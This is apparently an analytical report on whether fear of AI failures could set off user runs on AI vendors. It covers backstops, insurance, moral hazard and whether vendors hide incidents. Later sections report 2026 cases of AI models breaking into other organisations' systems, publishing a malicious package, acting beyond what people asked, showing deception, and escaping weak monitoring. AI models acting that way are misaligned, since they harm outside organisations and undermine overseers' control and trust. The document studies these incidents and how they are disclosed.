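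Few customers left CrowdStrike after the outage. The company reported a gross retention rate of 97% for the following quarter, meaning that customers who had left altogether over the previous year accounted for about 3% of its recurring revenue. The rate doesn't count customers who stayed but spent less. Many contracts weren't yet due for renewal, but the rate was still 97% a year later. The damage appeared mainly in slower growth. CrowdStrike added $153 million of annual recurring revenue in the quarter after the outage, down from $223 million in the same quarter of 2023.

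CrowdStrike identified the fault behind its July 2024 outage within hours and offered customers extra products, which probably helped it keep them. Replacing security software on thousands of computers also takes months, whereas AI customers can often switch vendors more easily. Ramp reports that 43% of Anthropic's business customers had switched from another AI vendor, so an AI vendor that made a comparable mistake would probably lose more of its customers to rivals than CrowdStrike did.

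There was also some reason to doubt CrowdStrike's rivals, because their products often had the same deep access to Windows that had allowed a bad update to crash the whole computer. Microsoft later worked with security companies to reduce that access. Customers nevertheless kept their security software, because going without it would have left them open to attack. AI security tools are probably also very hard to give up, but a firm whose chatbot merely saves its staff some time could do without it for a month.

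## Whether a backstop could prevent a run

Depositors have no reason to rush to the bank if they are sure they can get their money later. Suppose the government guarantees the 1.813 that the bank in Diamond's example promises each depositor who waits. A depositor who doesn't need cash now does better by waiting than by taking 1.28 early, even if the other 99 withdraw. Only the 25 who need their money early take it out. The bank pays the other 75 from its own assets, so the guarantee costs the government nothing.

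A lender of last resort, usually a central bank, protects a bank by lending it cash during a panic. If all 100 depositors withdraw, the bank owes 128 but can raise only 100 by selling its assets early. If it holds the assets, they will grow to 200, so a central bank that lends it 128 can expect repayment with interest.

These promises work only if people know about them beforehand and trust them. When customers queued outside Northern Rock in 2007, British deposit insurance covered all of the first £2,000 and 90% of the next £33,000. The queues formed after the BBC reported that the bank had asked the Bank of England for emergency support, so news of the rescue helped start the run. The queues ended once the government promised to cover all the bank's deposits.

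### The threshold with a backstop

Suppose a backstop for AI covers a share k of c, the loss from others leaving. Staying then pays b minus (1 − k)c times the share who leave. A user at the margin still expects half of the others to leave, so the run threshold falls from c/2 − s to (1 − k)c/2 − s. With c = 8 and s = 1, the results are:

| Share of the loss covered (k) | Run threshold | Users should stay whatever others do if b is above |
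|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 7 |
| 25% | 2 | 5 |
| 50% | 1 | 3 |
| 75% | 0 | 1 |
| 100% | −1 | −1 |

If an incident lowers b to 2, users leave if there is no backstop but stay if a backstop covers half of the loss. With private errors of the size assumed earlier, about 8% still leave by mistake when there is a backstop, compared with about 92% who leave without one. The backstop pays out about 0.3 per user.

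The last column matters when everyone learns of the incident from the same news, because either a run or no run can then occur. At b = 2, cover of just over 25% is enough to prevent a run if users rely mainly on their own estimates. Cover must exceed 62.5% to rule out a run regardless of what users expect each other to do.

If users doubt that a backstop will pay, the effect is the same as if it covered less. If they see only an even chance that a backstop covering the whole loss will pay, it works like one that is certain to cover half.

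### What an AI backstop could cover

Compensating users for harm from the AI itself does not lower c, because that harm does not depend on how many others leave. Compensation does make users react less to bad news at first. In the spillover example, news from vendor A doubled the expected yearly rate of 20-unit incidents at vendor B to 20%, and a fifth of B's customers left. Suppose insurance pays half of any harm, at a fair premium of 1. The same news now lowers b by 1 instead of 2, so only a tenth leave. But at renewal the insurer will double the premium to match the new risk, and another tenth will leave. This kind of insurance only delays the departures, unless the insurer has better information than its customers and keeps the premium down.

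Cover for harm to third parties, such as a hospital's patients, mainly ensures that victims get paid. It lowers c only where a user's legal exposure grows as other users leave. For example, if other hospitals stopped using AI, a hospital that kept using it could no longer argue that this was normal practice, but it would worry less if an insurer paid its damages.

A guarantee of continued service lowers c most directly, because the main financial reason to leave early is fear that the vendor will close at short notice. It could take three forms:

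- A fallback model, from the same vendor or a rival, could take over the work. Deployers would have to test it beforehand, and it may be worse at some tasks.
- Under an escrow agreement, an independent holder keeps a copy of the model and releases it if the vendor fails. Few customers have the computers and staff to run a leading model, and the copy would attract thieves.
- Step-in rights let another company take over the running of the service. Deployers keep the same model, so they have little to rebuild.

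Step-in rights look the most useful for a large vendor, and they might not be very expensive. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, so a year's service at that rate would cost about $5 billion. Revenue then roughly doubled, so the yearly cost may have been nearer $10 billion by the autumn, although it would fall if customers left in a run. None of the three would have helped much when the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5, since a new operator would presumably have had to obey the same order.

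Suppose 6 of the 8 units of c come from a vendor's sudden closure and 2 from a weaker legal defence. A full guarantee of service would then lower c to 2 and the run threshold from 3 to 0, while full liability cover would lower c only to 6 and the threshold to 2. These proportions are invented, and for a hospital the legal part could easily be larger.

### Sound tools, unsafe tools and pauses

A guarantee is cheap only if what it guarantees is sound. If the assets in Diamond's bank grew by half instead of doubling, the bank would have only 102 of the 136 it owed the 75 depositors who waited. The guarantee would still prevent a run, but the government would have to pay the missing 34.

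A backstop for an unsafe AI tool would also let the tool go on hurting people. Suppose a tool is worth 2 units a year to each of its 1,000 users, and each user's use of it does 5 units of harm a year to other people. If users must pay for that harm, b is −3 and they leave. If a backstop pays for it, they stay, and the tool does 5,000 units of harm a year to produce 2,000 units of benefit, so in this case users ought to leave.

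Central banks face the same problem. They traditionally try to lend only to banks that are sound but short of cash, and they have examiners and accounts to help them identify those banks. After an AI failure, nobody may know for days or weeks whether the tool is sound, which is a good argument for pausing it.

When a vendor pauses an AI tool, it prevents further harm while investigators work and spares managers the blame for being the last to keep using it. This is only superficially like a bank's suspension of withdrawals, which keeps deposits in the bank and protects the assets that will repay depositors later, because a pause stops everyone from using the tool. Both measures are hard on people with urgent needs, such as a depositor with a bill to pay or a clinic that can't manage without the tool.

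A long pause could make a run easier. Users who have already retrained their staff and returned to manual work have paid the switching cost s and can't recover it. A user who returns to the tool gains b, minus c times the share of users who stay away, minus the cost of setting the tool up again, while staying away costs nothing more. With a setup cost of 0.5, users return only if b is above c/2 + 0.5, or 4.5. Before the pause, they would have stayed if b was above 3. A pause of a few days avoids this problem because most users will wait.

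### What insurers offered in late 2026

Insurers have been excluding AI from general policies faster than they have been creating new cover for it. In 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability policies, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). The other two remove only parts of that cover.

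By September, more than 60 groups of insurers had filed to use AI exclusions, and state regulators had approved over 80% of requests (Allen, 2026, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*). A review cited by Rosanes (2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*) found 2,369 exclusion records in 49 states by mid-year. By November, the exclusions were spreading to professional liability policies too, and most policyholders had not checked their cover (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*).

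A filing permits an insurer to exclude AI, but the insurer might not do so. AIG, for example, told regulators that it had no current plans to exclude AI. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) summarises a study by the research organisation RAND, which found no data on how many insurers had adopted the ISO wording. RAND classed most insurers as having policies that neither include nor exclude AI. Their customers may be covered, but might have to go to court to find out.

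Specialist cover exists on a much smaller scale. Allen reports limits of up to $25 million per customer from Armilla and $50 million from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Munich Re sells a policy that pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Rosanes (2026) reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that, in August 2026, none of the insurers licensed by states to sell standard policies offered a replacement for the excluded cover. The vendors themselves have limited cover. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million for AI risks, a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a single copyright case. Vendors' contracts typically limit their liability to a business customer to about a year's fees, with exceptions for some copyright claims.

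Insurers worry most about one vendor's mistake producing claims from many customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon put the number of losses at 1,000 or 10,000. If 1,000 customers each had a valid claim for $50 million, the bill would be $50 billion. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) expect private insurers to cope, with difficulty, with catastrophes in the low tens of billions. They therefore advise insurers to exclude losses caused by the failure of an outside vendor's model, at least for now. The exclusion makes sense for insurers, but it would remove cover for the kind of joint failure that seems most likely to start a run.

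Whether AI is too risky to insure is disputed. Allen notes that the cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. But RAND found that 150 of the 249 cases in one database concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. Such cases are weak evidence of the risk to a company that only uses a model. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect fears that AI is uninsurable to prove exaggerated, because existing policies pay some AI claims and a dedicated market can grow, as one did for cyberattacks. Allen replies that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. Some of these writers have a stake in the matter. The nonprofit Fathom funded Allen's study and promotes a licensing scheme that the study recommends, and Trout works for AIUC.

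### Would insurers leaving together be a run?

An insurer may have reason to stop covering AI when others do. Suppose 80 careful deployers each cost an insurer 1 a year in claims and 20 careless ones each cost 5. Insurers that share these customers evenly break even at a premium of 1.8. Then suppose all but one insurer exclude AI. The careless deployers want cover most, so perhaps all 20 come to the remaining insurer, but only 20 of the careful ones do. The average cost is then 3, and the insurer must raise its premium or stop covering AI too.

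However, the last insurer left in the market has no competitors, so it can charge more, and high prices attract new insurers. Several specialists entered the market while general insurers were filing exclusions. The retreat so far looks more like a shared reaction than a run, because it has been gradual and the ISO wording made it easy for many insurers to respond to the same lawsuits in the same way.

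The September 11 attacks in 2001 produced something much closer to a run. Aviation insurers gave notice that they would cancel cover for war and terrorism within a week, and property insurers excluded terrorism as policies came up for renewal. Trout and colleagues describe how airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance requirements in their loans, which threatened to ground aircraft and halted large construction projects until governments stepped in. They fear the same sequence after an AI disaster, with procurement departments refusing to approve tools that nobody will insure.

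If insurers stopped covering AI, they could start a run among users even if they were only reacting to the same news. In the stay-or-leave model with c = 8 and s = 1, suppose 40% of users have to give up AI because they cannot get cover. A user at the margin expects half of the remaining users to leave too, for a total of 70%. This raises the run threshold from 3 to 4.6 (0.7 × 8 − 1), so users whose b is 4 would leave even though they don't need insurance themselves.

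If yearly renewals are spread evenly, about a twelfth of firms would lose cover each month, which would give governments and new insurers some time to respond. Consumers don't need insurance to use a chatbot, so 40% is probably too high for users as a whole, though perhaps not for hospitals or banks.

### The nuclear and terrorism precedents

American law already has two backstops for losses too large for private insurers. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 let electricity companies build nuclear plants when insurers would not cover a severe accident. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 brought insurers back to terrorism coverage after the September 11 attacks.

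| | Nuclear accidents | Terrorism |
|---|---|---|
| First losses | Private insurers pay about $500 million | Each insurer pays up to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance covered |
| Next losses | Reactor operators jointly pay about $13 billion | The government pays 80% and the insurer 20% |
| Beyond that | Congress decides how to compensate victims | No cover above $100 billion a year |

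According to Trout and colleagues, if a nuclear accident cost $5 billion, insurers would pay $500 million and reactor operators the other $4.5 billion. For terrorism, the government pays only if the industry's losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in a year. An insurer with $1 billion in relevant premiums and $700 million in claims would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in total. The government would pay the other $400 million and could later recover some or all of it through a surcharge on policyholders.

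Backstops of this kind need political support to survive. The House of Representatives voted in June 2026 to extend the terrorism insurance programme to 2034 (Hemenway, 2026, *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*), but it had still not been reauthorised by the 25th anniversary of the 9/11 attacks (Hemenway, 2026, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*).

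Several proposals would adapt these schemes to AI. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argued for clear liability and compulsory insurance, with insurers acting partly as regulators. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) argued that the government should be the insurer of last resort. Trout and colleagues now suggest a mutual insurer owned by leading AI developers, with bonds that pass some of the risk to investors and government cover for losses above that. Allen also prefers the nuclear structure, because it makes the industry pay before taxpayers do, and would build it in stages. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes a first step that needs no fund. The federal government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and could require them to do the same for severe AI failures.

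The nuclear scheme may not transfer well to AI. Allen notes that it covers roughly a hundred reactors in known places under one regulator, whereas companies have built AI into millions of business processes. There are also fewer AI vendors to share the bill. Spreading $13 billion over a hundred reactors comes to $130 million each, but five AI vendors would owe $2.6 billion each, just after a disaster, when they might all be losing customers. Anthropic could afford this with the money it raised in 2026, but a smaller vendor might not, so a fund meant to contain one vendor's failure could weaken its rivals.

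Lawyers would also have to agree on what counts as an AI catastrophe. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) identifies this as a likely source of disputes. After a cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers, who argued that the attack was an act of war, which the policies excluded. The parties settled in January 2024. A payment that takes six years may compensate victims, but it won't reassure users who have to decide this week whether to keep using an AI service.

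These proposals mostly concern compensation for harm. They could keep insurance available, so that users don't have to leave for lack of cover, and they would lower c for users who fear lawsuits. They would do little for a deployer that fears its vendor will close, because none centres on keeping the service running.

### Moral hazard

People who are insured against a loss have less reason to prevent it, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose a deployer can spend 1 unit a year on checks that reduce the yearly chance of an incident costing 20 units from 20% to 10%. Without insurance, the checks save the deployer 2 units a year on average, so it pays for them. If insurance covers 60% of the harm at a fixed premium, the checks save the deployer only 0.8 units, less than they cost, so it drops them and incidents become twice as likely.

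There is some evidence that backstops can make insured firms less careful. Trout and colleagues cite research suggesting that the terrorism programme has had this effect, which they attribute to its design as a subsidy. Price-Anderson, by contrast, makes the industry bear the early losses and has brought the government a modest net income.

One remedy is a deductible, which leaves the first part of any loss with the deployer. If the deployer bears the first 12 of the 20 units, the checks save it 1.2, which is more than they cost. Another is a risk-based premium. With 60% cover, a fair premium is 2.4 without the checks and 1.2 with them. The checks then save the deployer 1.2 in premiums and 0.8 in uninsured losses, so it has as much reason to be careful as it had without insurance.

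Risk-based premiums depend on inspection, because the insurer has to know whether the deployer really carries out the checks. AIUC insures only AI agents that pass its own standard, and has them tested every quarter. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* points to cyber insurance as a model, because cyber insurers ask about a customer's safeguards and charge less for good ones. But the record of cyber insurance is disputed. Allen cites a study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that concluded that insurers competed on price, enforced their security requirements inconsistently and may have helped to finance ransomware by reimbursing ransoms. Inspection is probably harder for AI, because a vendor can update a model the day after an inspector tests it.

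Deductibles also conflict with the purpose of a backstop, though less than they first appear to. In the model, covering half of c leaves the run threshold at 1, while covering all of it lowers the threshold to −1. But the two kinds of loss have different causes. A deployer can make an incident less likely by checking its AI, so it should bear part of the loss from the incident itself. It has almost no influence over whether thousands of other users leave, so fully covering the loss from their departure would hardly make it more careless.

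If customers know that an AI service will continue even if its vendor fails, they have less reason to ask whether the vendor can pay its bills, and the vendor can take on larger commitments without alarming them. A continuity fund could counter this by charging each vendor a premium that rises with the ratio of its fixed commitments to its cash. At the end of 2026, OpenAI would probably have paid a higher premium than Anthropic.

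## Whether fear of a run makes firms hide incidents

A vendor that fears a run may decide that the easiest way to protect itself is to keep incidents secret. Whether secrecy benefits the vendor depends mostly on how likely outsiders are to find out.

Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a vendor 20 in repairs and refunds and brings a 10% chance of a run that would cost it 500. The expected cost of disclosure is 20 + 0.1 × 500, or 70. If the vendor says nothing, there is a 20% chance that the incident comes out. If it does, the vendor pays the 20 plus a fine of 100, and the chance of a run is 30% because customers are angry about the cover-up. Exposure would therefore cost 270 on average, and the expected cost of silence is 0.2 × 270, or 54. Since this is less than 70, the vendor stays silent. It would disclose only if the chance of discovery were above 70/270, or about 26%.

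The choice is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Cost of disclosure | Cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 54 | Silence |
| No run can happen | 20 | 24 | Disclosure |
| The chance of discovery is 30% | 70 | 81 | Disclosure |
| There is no fine | 70 | 34 | Silence |
| The chance of a run is 1% after disclosure and 3% after exposure | 25 | 27 | Disclosure |

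In this example, the vendor stays quiet because it fears a run, and it would disclose if no run could happen. But a vendor with more than a one-in-three chance of discovery should disclose however costly a run would be, because a run is then more likely if it stays silent than if it discloses.

### What the vendor leaves out of its sums

The vendor has no reason to count the effects on anyone else. Suppose a run would cost its rivals 1,500, and news of the defect is worth 160 to other companies because it lets them avoid a 40% chance of an accident costing 400. If the vendor stays silent, the other companies get this benefit only in the 20% of cases in which the incident comes out anyway.

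| | Disclosure | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the vendor | 70 | 54 |
| Expected cost of a run to rivals | 150 | 90 |
| Fine, which the public receives | 0 | −20 |
| Value to others of learning about the defect | −160 | −32 |
| Total | 60 | 92 |

Disclosure is better for everyone taken together, but the vendor prefers silence. Disclosure helps others by giving them news of the defect, but it also raises the overall chance of a run from 6% to 10%, so a rival that cared only about the run would also prefer silence. If news of the defect were worth less than 120, silence would be better overall.

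In July 2026, one firm's disclosure of an AI incident was useful to a direct competitor. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity tests two days after OpenAI said its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. One model had reached a live database, another had published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, and a third had scanned about 9,000 targets.

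Secrecy also hurts vendors that have nothing to hide. The earlier spillover example assumed that every incident becomes public, so six quiet years at other vendors almost exactly offset an incident at vendor A. If only a fifth of incidents become public, those six years lower the chance that all models share a defect only from 60% to 52%. Customers of vendor B should then expect a yearly incident rate of 18% instead of 10%, even if B has hidden nothing.

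### Why silence might not work

In theory, customers can force companies to disclose by assuming the worst about any company that stays silent. Grossman showed this in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), as did Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

Suppose five vendors had 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 incidents last year. Each can prove its number or stay silent, but cannot lie. If all stay silent, customers assume each had the average of 2, so the vendors with 0 and 1 have good reason to publish. The average among the silent vendors is then 3, so the vendor with 2 publishes. That raises the average to 3.5, so the vendor with 3 publishes too. Customers can then work out the remaining silent vendor's number.

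This argument requires customers to be sure that the vendor knows its own record. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) shows that companies can withhold bad news when customers think they may not have the information. Suppose there is an even chance that any given vendor has never checked. Vendors with 0, 1 or 2 incidents still publish, but those with 3 or 4 can stay silent and pass for vendors that never checked. Customers should assume that a silent vendor has had about 2.4 incidents, so vendors with 3 or 4 look better by staying silent.

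Customers also tend to be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in the laboratory. One player saw a secret number and chose whether to reveal it to another player, who had to guess it. The first player did better if the guess was high. Players often hid low numbers, and guessers did not lower their guesses enough when the first player revealed nothing.

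AI vendors can take advantage of customers who overlook silence about incidents or can't interpret it. Few customers know how many tests a vendor runs or whether anyone reads the results, so they can't tell whether a vendor that reports no incidents is safe, is hiding them or doesn't know about them. Large business customers could ask for an incident history before signing a contract, which would make silence harder to overlook.

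### When ignorance keeps people calm

Some banking theorists defend secrecy. In *Ignorance, Debt, and Financial Crises*, Dang, Gorton and Holmström argue that short-term debt works well as money because nobody has a reason to investigate it. Suppose a claim on a bank pays 100, or whatever the bank's assets are worth if that is less. If the assets are worth either 110 or 190, the claim pays 100 either way, so its holder gains nothing by checking.

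Then bad news lowers the two possible values to 60 and 140. The claim will pay 60 or 100, so at even odds it is worth 80. A buyer who secretly checks, and buys at 80 only if the claim will pay 100, gains 10 on average. If checking costs 5, it is now profitable. Everyone else has to worry about trading with someone who knows more, and may refuse to trade. In this theory, publishing more information in good times can cause the suspicion that makes the system fail.

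Goldstein and Leitner (2018) reach a more moderate conclusion in *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure*. In their model, a regulator that knows which banks are weak should reveal nothing in normal times and only part of what it knows in bad times.

The stay-or-leave model can illustrate this with ten vendors, each with a separate group of customers. As before, c is 8, s is 1 and the run threshold is 3. Four vendors have sound tools with a b of 5, and six have weak tools with a b of 1. Customers who can't tell them apart expect a b of 2.6, which is below the threshold, so they leave all ten. If a regulator reveals which vendors are sound, those four keep their customers. But if it passes the four sound vendors and three of the weak ones without saying which is which, customers of those seven expect about 3.3 and stay. Customers of the three weak vendors that passed also gain, because a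 tool worth 1 is better than the −1 they get from leaving.

This result depends on the weak tools being worth having. If they were worth −2, a regulator could still group one with the four sound ones, since the average would be 3.6, but that vendor's customers would be better off leaving. Bank depositors lose nothing by not knowing about a bad loan as long as they get their money back, but a hospital's patients can be harmed by a defect that nobody has told the hospital about. So the argument for opacity is reasonable for news about a vendor's finances and much weaker for news about the safety of its product.

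Disclosure is also safer when there is a backstop. In May 2009 American regulators published stress test results for 19 large banks and said ten of them needed about $75 billion more capital in total. Markets calmed, probably in part because the government had promised to supply any capital the banks couldn't raise themselves.

### What banks pay to avoid looking weak

Banks' reluctance to borrow from the central bank is good evidence that fear of a run can make companies hide trouble. During the financial crisis, American banks could borrow from the Federal Reserve's discount window, its standing facility for emergency loans, but feared others would see borrowing as a sign of weakness. The Fed therefore began auctioning loans in December 2007. Many banks bid on the same fixed dates, so bidding revealed less about any one bank.

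*Discount Window Stigma During the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues, 2015) found that banks would pay about 0.44 percentage points more to avoid borrowing from the Federal Reserve's discount window, or about $340,000 on a four-week loan of $1 billion. The premium rose to 1.26 points after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.

The banks' fear probably had some basis. Anbil's *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2018) examines an episode in the Great Depression when newspapers published the names of some banks that had secretly taken emergency government loans. Depositors withdrew more from these banks than from other borrowing banks whose names stayed secret.

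The banking evidence shows that fear of a run can give firms a strong motive to hide incidents, but it doesn't establish how strong that motive is among AI vendors, whose customers have no shared pool of cash to withdraw before others do.

### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

Outsiders were the first to reveal several of the best-known AI incidents of 2026, and they helped uncover the rest. They included METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests them.

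| Event | Who made it public | The company's part |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, in mid-July | OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible |
| Claude models entered three organisations' systems | Anthropic, on 30 July | It had searched its records after OpenAI's announcement |
| Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test | The UK AI Security Institute, on 4 August | Anthropic began its own analysis |
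| Claude entered a fourth organisation's systems in January | Anthropic, by 9 September | It found the case while collecting records for METR |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | *The Wall Street Journal*, on 28 September | OpenAI confirmed the story the same day |

Hugging Face announced the intrusion before anyone had publicly said whose AI was responsible. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, already suspected a leading AI laboratory because the attacker was so sophisticated, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own in 'unprecedented' hack* (2026). OpenAI took responsibility the following week, so it is unclear whether the company would have come forward if Hugging Face had said nothing.

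OpenAI was fairly open after that. It brought in METR to investigate, and in late August it published its own report, which Washenko (2026) describes in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI also said on 18 August that it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

Anthropic seems to have been unaware of its incidents rather than secretive about them. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' behaviour in tests. This search missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic came across in August, one of which contained an incident from January that had gone unnoticed for seven months. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing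 else as serious.

Anthropic announced its own break-ins nine days after a rival had announced one. This is mild evidence that it did not badly fear a sector-wide run, because a second vendor's incident suggests that vendors share a defect. But Anthropic may have expected METR or one of the affected organisations to reveal the incidents eventually, and a company's bad news attracts less attention when a rival has just had worse.

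Customers did not visibly punish either company for these disclosures. Ramp's figures show that the share of businesses paying each company rose slightly from July to August, and ChatGPT kept gaining users through September and October despite the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's revenue stalled that autumn, but insiders did not attribute this to distrust.

The 10% chance of a run in the first example therefore looks too high for incidents like these. If the chance is nearer 1%, disclosure is the cheaper choice, as the last row of the first table shows. But vendors may disclose mainly the incidents they expect customers to forgive. We can't learn from the record how customers would react to an incident that a vendor thought too damaging to admit.

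### Whether anyone has shown a motive of avoiding a run

No company in the disputes of autumn 2026 said it had withheld anything for fear of a run, and critics did not accuse any of them of doing so. That motive is at most an inference, and each case has simpler explanations.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that, after the *Journal* broke the story, the company confirmed it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking with them. Companies rarely announce products they have decided not to sell, so fear of a run is not needed to explain OpenAI's earlier silence. A company trying to protect trust in AI would also have been unlikely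 to volunteer the word "deception".

The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers is harder to judge. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, but did not say what the information was. It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

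Korbak said that OpenAI had cited the way Korbak communicated with METR as the reason for the dismissal, and that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

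Those interests could include keeping customers, but they could equally include protecting trade secrets. METR published its report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, so the October dismissals could not have kept it secret. Whatever OpenAI intended, the dismissals may still make other employees more cautious about what they tell outside evaluators, as the researchers feared.

In autumn 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's redactions kept from the public most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. That is a fear of rivals, which would make sense even if a run were impossible.

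METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, including unflattering ones, and say whether they depended on redacted evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Readers could not check all of the evidence for this judgement.

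An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined the risk that Anthropic's models would act against their developers' intentions. The reviewers worked from the company's internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing, so the public learned that the examples existed and how METR interpreted them. The risk report also contains admissions that a secretive company would have avoided. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists an instance of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources and a training run that directly rewarded misaligned behaviour.

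Companies can also make an incident seem less serious by choosing how to explain it. Anthropic wrote to Congress that its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", meaning an outside partner had mistakenly connected a test to the internet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, notes that the company later retreated from this letter, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed it could have handled the matter better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor security but also two faults in the models themselves: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

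The explanation matters for a run because a faulty test set-up is one partner's mistake, while other vendors' models might share a fault in how a model reasons. A vendor that feared a run would prefer to blame the test set-up, but so would one that feared lawsuits or new regulation, and the audience for this letter was Congress.

Internal documents would be much better evidence because they could show the motive directly. For example, a lawsuit or an inquiry might uncover a memo in which executives discussed how customers across the industry would react to an incident. Another test is whether companies publicise their rivals' failures. They should do so if they fear losing customers to each other, and keep quiet if they fear a run.

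### Reporting in confidence, as pilots do

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration set up a confidential reporting system the following year. NASA has run it since 1976, because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but the waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

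A similar system for AI would change the vendor's calculation. Suppose a confidential report costs the vendor 20, and the risk of a leak brings a 2% chance of a run, which adds an expected cost of 10. The total of 30 is less than the 54 for silence, so the vendor reports. If the agency warns other companies, they gain the full 160 from learning about the defect. On these numbers, confidential reporting is better overall than either public disclosure or silence.

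The numbers make it look better than it is, however, because they don't count what users lose. Users would go on relying on a tool without knowing about a failure that might have changed their minds. Removing names would also protect AI vendors less than it protects pilots, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of leading AI vendors. A description of the incident would often be enough to identify the vendor.

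Aviation keeps near-miss reports confidential, but the public loses little because separate investigators publish detailed reports on accidents. AI could adopt the same division, with confidential reports for near misses and public ones for incidents that harm someone outside the company. The break-in at Hugging Face would have been public under that rule.

### Publishing late or without names

Delaying disclosure can remove much of the stigma while preserving the record. Since 2010, American law has required the Federal Reserve to publish the names of discount window borrowers after about two years, when the news is too old to start a run. Software researchers use a shorter delay. Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws, normally gives a company 90 days to fix one before publishing the details.

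The 90-day model suits AI flaws that attackers could exploit. Some delay also gives staff time to test a fix, and rushed security patches likely caused several bank outages in November 2026. In the meantime, the public relies on outdated information. That is tolerable while the vendor is fixing the flaw, but two years would be far too long for a flaw that is still hurting people.

Publishing findings from several companies together hides which company had an incident. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave each company a private report and published six main findings. The companies could approve the release of non-public evidence. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that regularly assessing a whole company is a more promising way to judge misalignment than assessing a single model at its release. A fixed schedule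 might also reduce the stigma, as it did for the Fed's auctions, because a report that appears every six months is not in itself a sign that something has gone wrong.

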